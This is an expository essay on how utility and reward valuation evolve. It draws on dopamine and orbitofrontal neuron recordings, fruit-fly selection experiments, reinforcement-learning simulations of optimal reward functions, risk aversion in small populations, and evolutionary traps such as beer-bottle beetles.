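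Dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Stauffer and colleagues recorded 83 of them while monkeys received juice from three gambles: 0.1 or 0.4 ml, 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and 0.9 or 1.2 ml. The better outcome always exceeded the average by 0.15 ml, so a neuron that measured only volume would have responded equally to the better outcome in all three. The neurons responded about twice as strongly in the middle gamble, where the utility curve was steepest. When juice arrived without warning, the responses of another 37 neurons to different amounts followed almost the same curve as the monkeys' choices, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.97.

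Robson and Robalino cite these results in support of substantive utility, the idea that measurable neural activity causes choices. The recordings fit that idea but don't establish it, because the monkeys were not choosing anything at the time. In a simulation, a learning program trained on the recorded responses learned to assign a higher value to a gamble on 0.1 or 1.2 ml than to one on 0.5 or 0.8 ml, although both average 0.65 ml. The monkeys had the same preference, so they could in principle have learned it from the dopamine signal. Stauffer and colleagues accept that the preference might originate elsewhere in the brain.

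The dopamine signal combines different features of a reward. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* reports that the signal grows with the size and probability of a reward and shrinks with delay and bitterness. An animal would need some signal of this kind to compare its wants on a common scale.

Recordings from dopamine neurons don't show whether the animal feels the signal as pleasure. Robson and Robalino describe a dispute between researchers who link dopamine mainly to learning and others, led by Kent Berridge, who link it to wanting. Pleasure seems to depend less on dopamine than on a few small brain sites with opioid receptors. The hedonic treadmill is a claim about feelings, so these recordings can't confirm it directly.

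### What the curves show about limits and adaptation

The top of the monkeys' utility scale is 1 only because the experimenters chose that number. Utility was still rising at 1.2 ml, the largest amount they tested, so the experiment gives no evidence of an upper limit.

The experiment does show a limit on how strongly dopamine neurons can signal a disappointing outcome. The neurons fire slowly at rest and cannot fire below zero, so they have roughly five times as much room to increase their firing as to decrease it. Their responses to the worse outcome of each gamble did not differ reliably between the three gambles, even though the same loss of 0.15 ml mattered more to the monkeys in the middle of the range. This limit may not be the only reason, since the curves might also be inaccurate measures of how much the monkeys minded a disappointment.

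The evidence on adaptation is less favourable to the models. In Robson's threshold model, a reward's utility is its percentile rank among the rewards the animal has been receiving, so if the range of rewards narrows, the whole S-shaped utility curve should shrink to fit the new range. But when Stauffer and colleagues measured monkeys' utility for rewards between 0 and 0.5 ml, they found only the lower, upward-bending part of the original curve. The monkeys apparently had not adapted to the narrower range, although they might have done so with longer experience of it.

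The dopamine neurons also did not adapt to the individual gambles. Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz had reported the opposite in 2005, in *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*. In their experiment, each picture signalled two amounts of liquid that a monkey might get. The neurons responded about equally to the larger amount in each pair, although the difference between actual and expected volume varied tenfold. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that the neurons in their study may not have adapted because the range of rewards was wider and the task more demanding. If so, dopamine neurons adapt only under some conditions.

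### Neurons that rescale without changing preferences

The orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, contains neurons whose firing follows the value of a particular good on offer. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes neurons there that respond to an odour associated with a juice, but respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. This is some of the evidence that the neurons track value and not just taste or smell.

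In 2009 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa reported that such neurons rescale to the range of values available. If the largest offer doubles, each extra drop of juice adds about half as much to the firing rate as before. Conen and Padoa-Schioppa found in a later experiment that the rescaling is incomplete (*Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex*, 2019).

Rescaling could help an animal choose correctly between similar offers. Suppose a neuron can add at most 20 spikes a second to its resting rate, and its rate varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2 spikes a second. If the neuron uses this full range for offers of up to 10 drops, each drop adds 2 spikes a second. An animal that compared two such neurons, one for each offer, would pick the smaller of two offers that differ by one drop 24% of the time. If offers never exceed 2 drops and the neurons rescale, each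 drop adds 10 spikes a second, and the animal makes that mistake about once in 5,000 choices.

Rescaling would also cause a problem if the brain simply compared firing rates. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which offers of juice A go up to 2 drops and offers of juice B go up to 5. One drop of A and 2.5 drops of B each produce half the maximum firing rate, so the animal should find them equally good. If offers of B now go up to 10 drops, it takes 5 drops of B to produce that rate. The animal would then want twice as much B in exchange for a drop of A, merely because larger offers of B had become available.

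In 220 sessions with two monkeys, researchers doubled or halved the range of amounts offered of one juice halfway through. The neurons that encode a juice's value rescale their firing to this range, so if the monkeys had chosen by comparing raw firing rates, the exchange rate between the juices would have changed by a factor of two. The ratio of the exchange rates in the two halves averaged 1.006, statistically indistinguishable from no change. Some later stage of the decision must therefore correct for the rescaling. Rustichini and colleagues propose that the connections from these neurons to the next stage change strength to match the range.

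This correction matters for bounded utility because it kept the limit on neurons' firing from limiting how much the monkeys valued juice. A neuron might reach its top firing rate at 5 drops in one session and at 10 in another, yet the monkeys traded one juice for the other in the same ratio in both. Rescaling can still be useful when the brain corrects for it, because it reduces the noise relative to the differences that matter. Rustichini and colleagues prove that, in their model of the decision, rescaling gives the highest average payoff if firing rises linearly with value.

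They also tested whether the neurons are most sensitive where offers are most common, as the threshold model predicts. In one session, a monkey was offered 0, 1, 2 or 3 drops of the preferred juice in 39, 169, 19 and 20 trials, respectively. Firing rose by nearly the same amount with each added drop. If it had followed percentile rank, about four fifths of the increase would have come between 0 and 1 drop, and about a tenth with each further drop. Across 447 responses of this kind, the average was close to a straight line, with a slight curve in the opposite direction from the one percentile rank would produce.

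These neurons therefore adapt to how wide the range is but not to how offers are spread within it. The threshold model seems to be right that they adapt but wrong about the spread. Their failure to adapt to the spread probably did the monkeys little harm, since Rustichini and colleagues calculate that the benefit of rescaling outweighed the loss from responding linearly when a curved response would have been better. They suggest that linear responses may also make an animal's choices more consistent, so that it is less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and yet C to A.

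### Range adaptation in people

Experimenters can seldom record from single neurons in people, but brain scanners can detect changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation* describes an experiment in which people chose between a fixed payment now and various later payments. The later payments covered a narrow range of values in one condition and a wide range in the other. Signals in several brain regions tracked the value of the later payment, and the results were consistent with a steeper response when the range was narrow. Because each measurement pools very many neurons, a steeper response could come from individual cells rescaling or from a change in which cells respond.

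Rescaling can also lead people to make bad choices. *Two sides of the same coin* (Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri, 2021) reports an experiment in which 800 participants learned the value of unfamiliar symbols by trial and error. In some pairs, one symbol had a 75% chance of 10 points and the other a 25% chance, so they were worth 7.5 and 2.5 points on average. In other pairs the prize was 1 point, so the symbols were worth 0.75 and 0.25. The experimenters then rearranged the pairs.

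A learner that divides each reward by the largest one in its pair will store the values 0.75 and 0.25 for both kinds of pair. This makes the low-stakes pair as easy to learn as the high-stakes one. But when the learner later chooses between the symbol worth 2.5 points and the one worth 0.75, it will remember them as 0.25 and 0.75 and pick the worse one, giving up 70% of the available points. The participants chose the worse symbol in this new pair more than half the time.

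Bavard and colleagues also found that making the learning stage easier led to more rescaling and more mistakes after the rearrangement. If the mistakes came from ordinary confusion, easier learning should have reduced them, because people who learn better should remember better. But the mistakes don't prove that people divide by the range, because someone who remembered only which symbol was better in each pair would make the same ones.

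A change of range altered the participants' preferences but not the monkeys', probably because the monkeys could see how much of each juice was on offer in every trial, so their brains could correct for the current range. The participants had to rely on values they had stored earlier, and if these were already rescaled, they no longer had the information needed to undo the rescaling. Adaptation may therefore distort choices most when people use a value learned in one setting to choose in another.

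Frydman and Jin (2022), in *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*, tested whether people adapt to how common each amount is. They varied the distribution of payoffs in a series of choices between a gamble and a certain sum. People's choices responded more to differences between payoffs they had seen often. In a separate task, people were faster and more accurate at comparing numbers they had seen often. People took more risks when large payoffs were more common, apparently because they perceived the gamble's prize more accurately.

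This is closer to the threshold model than the monkeys' neurons were. It also means that someone's apparent attitude to risk can depend on which payoffs they have seen recently. But the payoffs were written numbers, so part of the effect could come from practice at reading certain numbers, which could sharpen choices between them without changing how people value money.

### A test of shared and independent risk

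Unlike ordinary economics, the theory of aggregate risk predicts that people will be more cautious when others share their luck. Robson and Robalino describe a 2024 experiment by Ryan Oprea and Robalino that tested this. A participant stacks up to 50 boxes, and a laser then fires at a random height. The participant earns a fixed sum per box if the laser misses the stack and nothing if it hits. Someone who cared only about average earnings would stack 25 boxes. People who did the task alone stacked 19.5 on average, giving up about 5% of expected earnings for a better chance of being paid.

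Each participant also did one of three social versions. In one, the participant's choice set the height of the stacks of 30 other people, and a single laser decided the outcome for everyone. The participant's own chances were the same as when playing alone, yet people stacked fewer boxes. They may have disliked gambling with other people's money, so in another version participants chose only for themselves, after seeing the stacks that 30 others had chosen. Again one laser fired at all of them, and people were still more cautious than when they played alone.

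Seeing other people's stacks could also have influenced participants, for example by leading them to imitate the others. The remaining version tested this by showing participants the others' stacks but hanging their own from the ceiling, where a low shot that destroyed the others' stacks would miss it. Any imitation should have had the same effect as before, but the extra caution disappeared. Participants took slightly more risk than when alone, though the difference was not statistically significant.

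A fear of falling behind does not easily explain this pattern. People with that fear should take more risks when luck is shared, because if they lose, the others usually will too. The results fit better with people placing extra value on winning when others lose, as the theory of relative offspring implies. They would also fit people who simply enjoy being the lucky one.

The effect is small. Oprea and Robalino measure attitudes to risk by assuming that the utility of earning *x* is *x*ʳ, where an *r* of 1 means indifference to risk. Robson and Robalino report that *r* averaged 0.738 when people played alone and fell by 0.0118 when they also decided for others. If that figure is correct, the drop corresponds to about a fifth of a box. Robson and Robalino call it statistically significant and compare it to the difference in risk aversion between men and women.

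The experiment also differs from the situation the theory describes. Selection would favour caution about risks shared with a large part of the population, but sharing a prize with 30 strangers makes almost no difference to anyone's share of the next generation. Oprea and Robalino have to assume that people inherited a rule of thumb that they also apply in small groups. That is possible, but the need for this extra assumption weakens the support the result gives the theory.

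### Whether brains adapt in order to choose well

Neurons adapt throughout the brain, including in regions not involved in choosing between rewards. In 1981 the biologist Simon Laughlin showed that certain cells in a fly's visual system respond most steeply to the contrast levels most common in its surroundings. These cells carry as much information as they can within a limited range of firing. Robson and colleagues note that the thresholds that minimise mistakes in their model also transmit the most information, as in Laughlin's work. An animal might therefore have adaptive utility because its neurons encode everything this way, rather than because selection shaped its valuations in particular.

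An experiment could in principle distinguish the two explanations. Neurons that only maximise information should divide their precision in proportion to how common each reward is, while neurons that selection shaped to avoid serious mistakes should follow Netzer's formula, which gives rare rewards a larger share. The orbitofrontal neurons' response is nearly a straight line, which fits neither prediction. Their rescaling is consistent with both explanations, since it would help to transmit information and to choose well.

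Even if recordings from living monkeys perfectly matched one of the predictions, they wouldn't show how rescaling evolved. The models assume that ancestral animals varied in how well they judged rewards and that better judges left more descendants, and the recordings can't test either assumption. Comparing related species whose food supplies vary by different amounts would help, as would finding inherited differences in rescaling that affect reproduction. Rescaling is useful today, so selection plausibly maintains it, but selection could do so because rescaling improves vision and hearing as well as choice.

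Inferring what a person ultimately wants from firing rates is even harder. A limit on how fast reward neurons can fire need not limit what the person wants, because people can also use arithmetic. Someone comparing a project that would save a thousand lives with one that would save ten thousand may feel equally moved by both, but can still work out that the second would save ten times as many. Recordings of their reward neurons alone would not show whether they act on the feeling or the calculation.

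## Experiments in which objectives evolve, in animals and in simulations

Experimenters can study how ways of valuing things evolve by running selection on fast-breeding animals or simulated creatures, then observing what the survivors want and how they learn. But the experimenters decide what counts as success and, in simulations, which parts of a creature can evolve, so their design partly determines the result.

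### Flies whose best choice changes every generation

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, let flies lay eggs on either of two jellies, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one jelly also contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. The flies then spent six hours with fresh dishes of both jellies, without quinine. The experimenters bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the jelly that had not been bitter, so flies left more descendants if they learned which jelly to avoid and still remembered hours later. Eight populations of 150 flies went through this selection, and eight control populations followed the same routine without quinine.

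The quinine alternated between orange and pineapple from one generation to the next, so an inborn preference for either was almost useless. Untrained flies lay about 58% of their eggs on orange. A type that always did so would have 58% of its eggs in the right place one generation and 42% the next, a geometric mean of 49.4%. The best fixed preference, an even split, gives 50%, which improves long-run growth by only 1.3%. A fly that learned perfectly would do about twice as well as either of these types.

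From about generation 15, the selected flies consistently avoided the jelly that had been bitter. By generation 23 they were still poor learners, but Mery and Kawecki estimate that their improved learning would give them a 15% advantage over the controls in long-run growth, other things being equal. If training shifted their choices equally in both directions, this advantage corresponds to about 7 percentage points more eggs on the right jelly.

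*Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) reports that the selected flies shifted their preference after a single 45-minute exposure to a bitter jelly, while the controls needed 135 or 225 minutes. The two groups did equally well after 315 minutes of training. The selected flies also remembered for longer: their training still had an effect after three hours, while the controls showed no effect after two. They learned better than the controls even with apple and tomato jellies, which their ancestors had never encountered.

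The flies' untrained preference for orange and their dislike of quinine did not change. From the first generation, they laid under 2% of their eggs on bitter jelly. Selection changed how quickly the flies learned and how long they remembered, but not the signal they learned from. This matches Robson and Robalino's model, in which a forager inherits what is always true (here, that quinine is bad) and learns what varies. It is a weak test of that model, though, because the dislike was already so strong that it had little room to grow, and nothing in the experiment's rules selected against it.

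### What better learning takes away

Flies can evolve to learn better within 15 generations, so it is puzzling that wild flies had not already done so. Mery looked for a disadvantage by raising ten eggs from each population alongside ten from a standard laboratory strain. When food was plentiful, the larvae of good and poor learners competed equally well. When it was scarce, the larvae of good learners did worse, although they had nothing to learn at that age. Crossing the selected populations with one another did not remove the disadvantage, so inbreeding is unlikely to be the cause.

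Using the ability to learn also has a drawback. In another of Mery's experiments, flies that faced a learning task every day laid fewer eggs than flies with nothing to learn. *Learning ability and longevity* reports a trade-off between learning and lifespan, in which flies from long-lived populations learned almost 40% less well when young.

The biologists Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki ran the reverse experiment, described in a 2014 *New York Times* column. Male fruit flies normally compete for females. When Hollis and Kawecki kept flies in monogamous pairs for a few dozen generations, the flies became worse at learning.

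These results make it more believable that finer discrimination would take resources an animal could use elsewhere, as economists' models assume. They don't confirm this directly, because Mery found that the selected flies learned and remembered better but found no sign that they had become better at telling the jellies apart.

### Which associations become easy to learn

Rats readily learn to avoid a flavour that preceded sickness, but they are slow to connect sickness with a sound or a light. Psychologists call this prepared learning. The usual explanation is that flavours predicted sickness in the rats' ancestral environment and sounds did not. This is plausible, but for a long time it was only a post hoc explanation. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) tested it by choosing which cue would be reliable.

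Their flies also chose where to lay eggs, but the two places differed in colour and smell. Carter (2016), in *“Prepared learning” in bats*, summarises the design. In one set of populations, colour always indicated where the quinine was and smell was only half as reliable. In a second set, smell was the reliable cue. Both cues were reliable in a third set, and neither was in a fourth. Each set had ten populations, which evolved for 40 generations. Where only smell was reliable, the flies became quicker to connect quinine with smells and slower to connect it with colours. Where only colour was reliable, the opposite happened.

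This is direct evidence for the kind of inherited readiness to learn that Rayo and Robson inferred from monkeys' fear of snakes. The flies' readiness depended on how reliable the cue was, as Rayo and Robson's model would predict. The flies still avoided a place because of the bitter taste, so the experiment concerns what flies learn to avoid, not how a new basic dislike could arise.

An earlier experiment by the same group examined when selection favors a fixed choice and when it favors learning. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, varied how reliable a fly's experience was and how constant the best action was over 30 generations. Whether learning evolved depended on the combination. This agrees with the earlier example of two options, in which an inherited preference beat a learner only if the same option was better in more than about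 69% of generations. More reliable experience would have raised that threshold. The laboratory lost the evolved flies in the pandemic shutdown, according to its page *experimental evolution of cognition*, so no one can test them further.

The simplest version of the theory predicts that learning should not evolve where one choice is always right. Mery and Kawecki also tested this prediction in flies, and learning ability improved anyway. An inborn preference takes many generations to become strong, and until then learning can make up for its weakness.

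Learning also sometimes sped up the evolution of the inborn preference and sometimes slowed it down. Suppose one fly is born to lay 50% of its eggs on the correct jelly and another 60%. If learning brings both to 90%, selection no longer favors the second fly, and the inborn preference stops improving. But if the second fly's stronger inborn preference helps it learn, the two might end at 55% and 80%. Learning has then widened the gap, so the preference evolves faster. In *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, Kawecki calls the fly results the first direct evidence for both effects.

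### Creatures that inherit a sense of what is good

The flies' dislike of quinine had evolved before any of these experiments. In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman instead simulated creatures whose likes and dislikes evolved from a random start. The creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat and predators to avoid, and each inherited two small neural networks. The evaluation network turned whatever the creature sensed into a single number for how good its situation was, and did not change during the creature's life. The action network chose what to do. It started from inherited settings, and learning then made the creature more likely to repeat actions that had improved its evaluation.

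A creature with a bad evaluation network could learn very efficiently to do harmful things. The program had no formula for fitness and did not score creatures on how good their evaluations were. Creatures reproduced once they had gathered enough energy, and died if they ran out of energy or met a predator. Populations that could both evolve and learn tended to survive longest.

In one long-lived population, Ackley and Littman compared how fast different genes changed. Early on, the genes for evaluating plants changed slowly, a sign that selection was removing most mutations in them, while the genes for acting towards plants varied more freely. Later the pattern reversed. Early creatures inherited a liking for plants and learned to approach them, but their descendants were born approaching them. A mutation that spoiled the liking then did less harm, because the creature went to the plants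 anyway.

If the same thing happens in animals, selection currently maintains most strictly the wants that animals still learn from. Once an inborn habit produces the behavior that a want used to teach, the want could drift. The evidence comes from a single simulated population, however, and Mery notes that in genetic models with more general assumptions, learning speeds up evolution only under narrow conditions. The simulation also doesn't show whether selection would build a utility function in the first place, as Vromen asks, because Ackley and Littman gave every creature a separate evaluation network from the start.

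### A simulation of Samuelson and Swinkels' agent

Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, simulated agents that accept an option when their taste for the option, *y*, plus their estimate of the advantage, δ, is above zero. The agents copied themselves into neighbouring squares on a 41-by-41 grid, with small random changes to *y* and, in some runs, to their estimates.

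They reject the idea that how much an animal wants something is unrelated to how much it raises fitness, which they attribute to Samuelson and Swinkels and to Rayo and Robson. They argue that this does not follow from the model. If animals usually underestimate the benefits of the most beneficial actions, the tastes that correct the error will be strongest for those actions. The logic is sound, but the economists' own claim is weaker. Rayo and Robson deny that the strength of a want is proportional to its object's contribution to fitness, so the two could still be correlated.

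The simulations add little to the argument. The correlation between *y* and number of offspring was 0.012 when agents underestimated an action and −0.0125 when they overestimated it. Both signs match the prediction, but correlations this small account for about 0.01% of the variation.

A second experiment tests whether the order in which wants and foresight evolve makes a difference. When agents began by underestimating the action, *y* rose to an average of 0.84 if tastes could evolve from the start and estimates only from step 150, compared with 0.63 if both could evolve from the start. Korb and Brumley take this as support for a history much like Yudkowsky's, in which wants came before foresight.

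In the simulation, the odds of the two actions stayed the same for every agent throughout a run, so the same action was always better. Any taste strong enough to make an agent choose that action every time did equally well, so selection could set a minimum for *y* without favouring any particular value above it. In Samuelson and Swinkels' model, circumstances differ from one choice to the next, so too strong a taste leads to mistakes and there is a best value. The simulation leaves out that variation, so a high average *y* is weak evidence of how strong real wants should be.

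### The optimal reward problem

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg put the question in a more general form in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). Given a particular kind of learner and a measure of fitness, which reward function would lead the learner to the highest fitness? Their answer is a definition:

*R*\* = the *R* that maximises Eₑ[ Eₕ[ *F*(*h*) | *R*, *e* ] ]

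To work out the right-hand side, we build one candidate reward function, *R*, into the learner. We draw an environment, *e*, from those the learner might be born into, and the learner lives out its life there, learning from *R*. The record of everything that happens to it is its history, *h*. We score that history by fitness, *F*, which might be the number of meals the learner ate. Averaging over many lives in the same environment gives the inner expectation, and averaging over environments gives the outer one. *R*\* is the candidate with the highest average. The learner sees only the rewards, not *F*.

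If fitness is among the candidate reward functions, *R*\* must do at least as well as fitness. It can't do better if the learner finds the best behaviour for each environment when rewarded with fitness. So when another reward function does better than fitness, it is because the learner is limited in some way, such as by a short life, a poor memory or an inability to plan.

Suppose an animal can get food only by opening a box, and the boxes are empty for the first 20 days of its life. Each day it has a 10% chance of opening a box by accident, and once an action has been rewarded, it repeats that action every day. If only food is rewarding, the animal can't start learning to open boxes until food appears, and it averages 12.1 meals over the first 20 days with food. If opening a box is rewarding in itself, it has an 88% chance of knowing how by the time food appears, and it averages 19.0 meals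 over the same period. Opening empty boxes has no immediate benefit to fitness, but an animal that finds it rewarding gets 57% more meals on average once there is food.

Singh and colleagues ran a richer version of this, with two boxes on a small grid and food that appeared only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function in their search included a reward for opening boxes, which resembles the play of young animals. The designers hadn't specified that play was useful, though they had made box-opening one of the things a reward function could reward.

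The best reward also depends on how long the learner lives. Suppose a fish is worth five worms, but an animal has only a 2% chance each day of learning to catch fish, against 50% for learning to dig up worms. Once it has learned, it gets one fish or one worm a day. Over a life of 10 days, an animal that pursues only fish will average about 5 worms' worth of food, while one that pursues only worms will average 9. Over 50 days, the fisher averages 94 and the worm-eater 49. Short-lived animals should therefore want worms and long-lived ones fish, even though a fish is worth the same to both. Singh and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in a simulated task with fish and worms.

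These results are consistent with Samuelson and Swinkels's view that wants other than fitness are useful because the agent is flawed. In their model the agent has mistaken beliefs, while here it learns too slowly. Both approaches are limited to finding the best wants for an agent whose flaws are fixed, whereas selection can also improve how the agent learns, as it did in the flies.

Unlike natural selection, the search compares a whole set of candidates and takes the best, so it can't get stuck at a reward function that every small change makes worse. Because it can try only finitely many candidates, each with finite values, the reward functions it finds are bounded whatever the task. The result is therefore not evidence about whether selection favours bounded utility.

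Later work lets the search change more. In *Eureka* (2024), Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues had a language model write reward functions as computer code for simulated robots. They trained a robot on each one, and the model then revised the most successful. Across 29 simulated environments, the resulting rewards beat ones written by human experts on 83% of tasks, and they often had little in common with the experts' versions. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues instead kept the reward fixed and used the search to improve the rule by which agents learn from it, which is closer to what happened to Mery and Kawecki's flies. Neither search works by births and deaths, so the results are much better evidence about which rewards and learning rules work well than about what natural selection would find.

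### Rewards that keep the learner dissatisfied

Rachit Dubey, Thomas Griffiths and Peter Dayan used the same approach to ask why people get used to good things and compare what they have with what they might have. In *The pursuit of happiness* (2022), they gave simulated learners a reward with up to three parts:

reward = *w*₁*r* + *w*₂(*r* − expectation) + *w*₃(*r* − aspiration).

Here *r* is the reward from the task itself, the expectation is the reward the learner had come to expect, and the aspiration is a standard it compares every outcome with. An ordinary learner has only the first part. Dubey and colleagues looked for the weights that led learners to collect the most *r*, and found that the other two parts often helped.

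An aspiration can help a learner explore. Suppose a learner is searching a grid for a single patch of food and values every untried square at zero. Without an aspiration, it gets a reward of zero from an empty square, so the square's value stays at zero and the learner has no reason to go elsewhere. With an aspiration of 0.1, an empty square brings a reward of −0.1. If the learner moves its estimate halfway towards each new reward, the square's value falls to −0.05 after one visit and −0.075 after two. Every untried square now looks better, so the learner moves on and finds the food sooner.

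The aspiration remains after the learner finds food. Suppose an ordinary learner finds food worth 1 on 5% of its steps, and a learner with an aspiration of 0.1, which is subtracted from its reward at every step, finds it on 8%. The ordinary learner's average reward is 0.05 and the other's is 0.08 − 0.1 = −0.02, so the one that eats more is less satisfied. Dubey and colleagues found this combination in many environments. Expectations helped most where rewards were rare or the environment changed. But learners kept searching for something better, and did worse than ordinary ones, when comparisons had too much weight or there were many similar options.

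Rayo and Becker's gatherer also gets used to whatever she has, but the cause is that her feelings are limited in strength and precision. Dubey's learners have neither limit, and their dissatisfaction is useful because it makes them explore. If comparison serves exploration, species with little left to discover should rely on it less, whereas Rayo and Becker's theory implies that they should adapt just as much. The theories also differ on average happiness, since Rayo and Becker's gatherer is happy about half the time however rich she becomes, while a learner with a high aspiration can be dissatisfied nearly all the time. Calling that learner unhappy assumes that it feels the reward it gives itself, which the simulation can't show.

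### Risk in small populations

Robson's rule assumes a large population, in which selection favors neither a safe option nor an independent gamble with the same average number of offspring. Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013) simulated small populations in *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*.

Each of their agents inherits a number *χ* between 0 and 1 and gambles once in its life. It scores 1/*χ* with probability *χ* and otherwise nothing, so every strategy scores 1 on average. An agent with *χ* = 1 always scores 1, and one with *χ* = 0.1 has a one-in-ten chance of scoring 10. Agents then reproduce in proportion to their scores, and the population always returns to the same size. If selection favored no particular value of *χ*, it would drift at random and average 0.5. In populations of 100, it averaged 0.694 after 950 generations, over 1,000 runs. Populations of 5,000 or 10,000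 evolved little or no preference for safety or risk.

Winners in a small population compete with themselves. Suppose 99 agents play safe and score 1 each, and the hundredth gambles with *χ* = 0.1. If it wins, it has 10 of the 109 points in the population, and so gets 9.17 of the 100 places in the next generation instead of 10. Since it wins one time in ten, it averages 0.917 offspring, 8% fewer than a safe player. In a population of 10,000 the same gamble lowers its average by only 0.09%. The biologist John Gillespie had derived an approximate formula for this in the 1970s, in which the fitness of a strategy is its mean minus its variance divided by the population size *N*. For these gambles that is

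1 − (1/*χ* − 1)/*N*.

Hintze and colleagues found that about half of Gillespie's penalty fitted their simulations almost exactly.

They suggest that this could explain human caution, because people lived for much of their history in groups of about 150. Risk aversion still evolved when 128 groups of 128 agents exchanged members, even if half of each group moved every generation. It weakened when agents played the gamble many times in their lives or also had a guaranteed income. The explanation therefore applies best to rare events with large consequences, such as competition for a mate.

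Much of the result depends on two features of the design. First, 1% of offspring in every generation get a new *χ* at random. In a population of 10,000, these mutations outweigh the gamblers' disadvantage of 0.09%, but if mutations were much rarer, selection might have time to remove gamblers even in a population of that size. The threshold of around 1,000 agents at which caution stops evolving may therefore depend as much on the mutation rate as on population size. Second, each group always fills the same number of places. If a lucky winner's group could grow, or send out more migrants than others, the winner's offspring would crowd one another less and gambling would be less of a disadvantage.

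A fixed number of places also limits how much any prize can be worth. In a population of 100, a winner can fill at most 100 places, so no prize, however large, would justify giving up a guaranteed average share for a less than 1% chance of the prize. By this standard, the value an individual places on offspring themselves should have an upper limit, which Robson's rule for large populations does not imply. The limit rises with the number of individuals competing for the same places, so for a type that competes with millions, it would almost never affect a choice.

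## Organisms and people in environments that selection did not prepare them for

If animals execute adaptations instead of pursuing fitness, they should keep wanting what their ancestors wanted even after it stops helping them reproduce. Biologists have found many animals that do this, mostly in places that people changed quickly. People have changed their own surroundings too, and writers on AI disagree about whether modern humans are a success or a failure by the standard of natural selection.

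### Beetles on beer bottles

In September 1981 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with beer bottles near Dongara in Western Australia. Males of this species fly a metre or two above the ground looking for females, which are large and flightless, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*. Gwynne and Rentz then put four empty bottles on open ground. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, according to their account, quoted in *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) by the Colorado radio station KUNC. Six males mounted the bottles, and each stayed until the researchers removed him. Another male held on to his bottle while ants bit his genitals.

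Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggest that the males were responding to the brown colour of the glass and to small bumps on it that reflected light much as a female's pitted surface does. Before people littered the roadsides, a male that approached anything large, brown and dimpled would nearly always have found a female. Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, report that the manufacturer later removed the bumps and the males went back to mating with females. The males' preference presumably stayed the same, and rangers have since seen male jewel beetles drawn to fluorescent orange safety clothing.

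Biologists call such a situation an evolutionary trap. According to Robertson and Blumstein, researchers demonstrate one by showing that animals prefer an option at least as much as the alternatives, and that those choosing it survive or reproduce less well. A male beetle can't father offspring with a bottle, but a test with four bottles can't show how many matings the population lost. The beetles are therefore better evidence that a want can persist when it no longer serves its function than that this harms a species.

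### A butterfly that evolved into a trap

The beetles' preference evolved long before the bottles arrived, but a preference can also become dangerous within decades of evolving. Singer and Parmesan (2018), in *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to exotic resource*, describe a population of Edith's checkerspot butterflies in a meadow in Carson City, Nevada. The butterflies originally laid their eggs on *Collinsia*, a small native annual that often withered before the caterpillars had finished feeding. Cattle ranching then brought in a foreign weed, ribwort plantain, which stayed green for longer. Caterpillars grew about 18% more slowly on plantain, but more of them survived.

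In similar populations that had never encountered plantain, no female preferred it, though about a fifth accepted both plants equally. In the meadow, about 7% of females preferred plantain in 1982 and about half did by 1990. The butterflies have one generation a year, so the odds that a female preferred plantain rose by about 38% per generation. The change was inherited, because when the researchers caught butterflies in 1983 and 1990 and raised the offspring of both groups on *Collinsia*, the offspring of the 1990 group still preferred plantain more often. By 2005 every female tested preferred it.

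Cattle grazing stopped late that year, after the meadow's owner died. Grass grew up around the plantain, and the places where butterflies might lay eggs became more than 7°C cooler than those on plants in the open. Searches from 2008 to 2012 found no butterflies. *Collinsia* grew mostly in drier ground that the grass did not smother, and Singer and Parmesan think the population would probably have survived if some females had still laid eggs on it. Butterflies from elsewhere recolonised the meadow in 2013–14, and all nine groups of caterpillars found in the 2014 search were on *Collinsia*.

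Singer and Parmesan infer from what happened to other warmth-loving butterflies, not from an experiment, that the cold killed the population. The change in preference is much better documented. Plantain was the better choice for as long as the cattle stayed, and selection favoured it regardless of how long that would be. Keeping only to *Collinsia* would not have been safe either. After a severe frost in 1988, the surviving butterflies were confined to a small sheltered area where no *Collinsia* grew.

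### How common traps are and whether populations escape

Robertson and Blumstein found 594 papers on evolutionary traps. Only 43 clearly demonstrated a trap in species with a known conservation status, but those papers covered 100 species. Of these species, 53% are threatened, compared with 12% of birds, 20% of mammals and 41% of amphibians. Traps may be endangering these animals, or, as Robertson and Blumstein acknowledge, biologists may study rare animals more closely. These figures also don't measure the share of all species in traps, because biologists look where they already suspect a problem. *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation* (Robertson and Chalfoun, 2016) calls traps increasingly common. That is plausible given how fast people are altering habitats, but a count of published cases can't confirm it.

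The belief that traps wipe out populations rests mostly on simulations. Robertson and Blumstein give two real examples, the Nevada butterfly and the Be'er Sheva fringe-fingered lizard. Singer and Parmesan point out that the butterfly case doesn't fit the usual definition of a trap, because the butterflies did better on plantain until the cattle left. The lizard lost one of its last two populations after people planted trees that gave its predators somewhere to perch.

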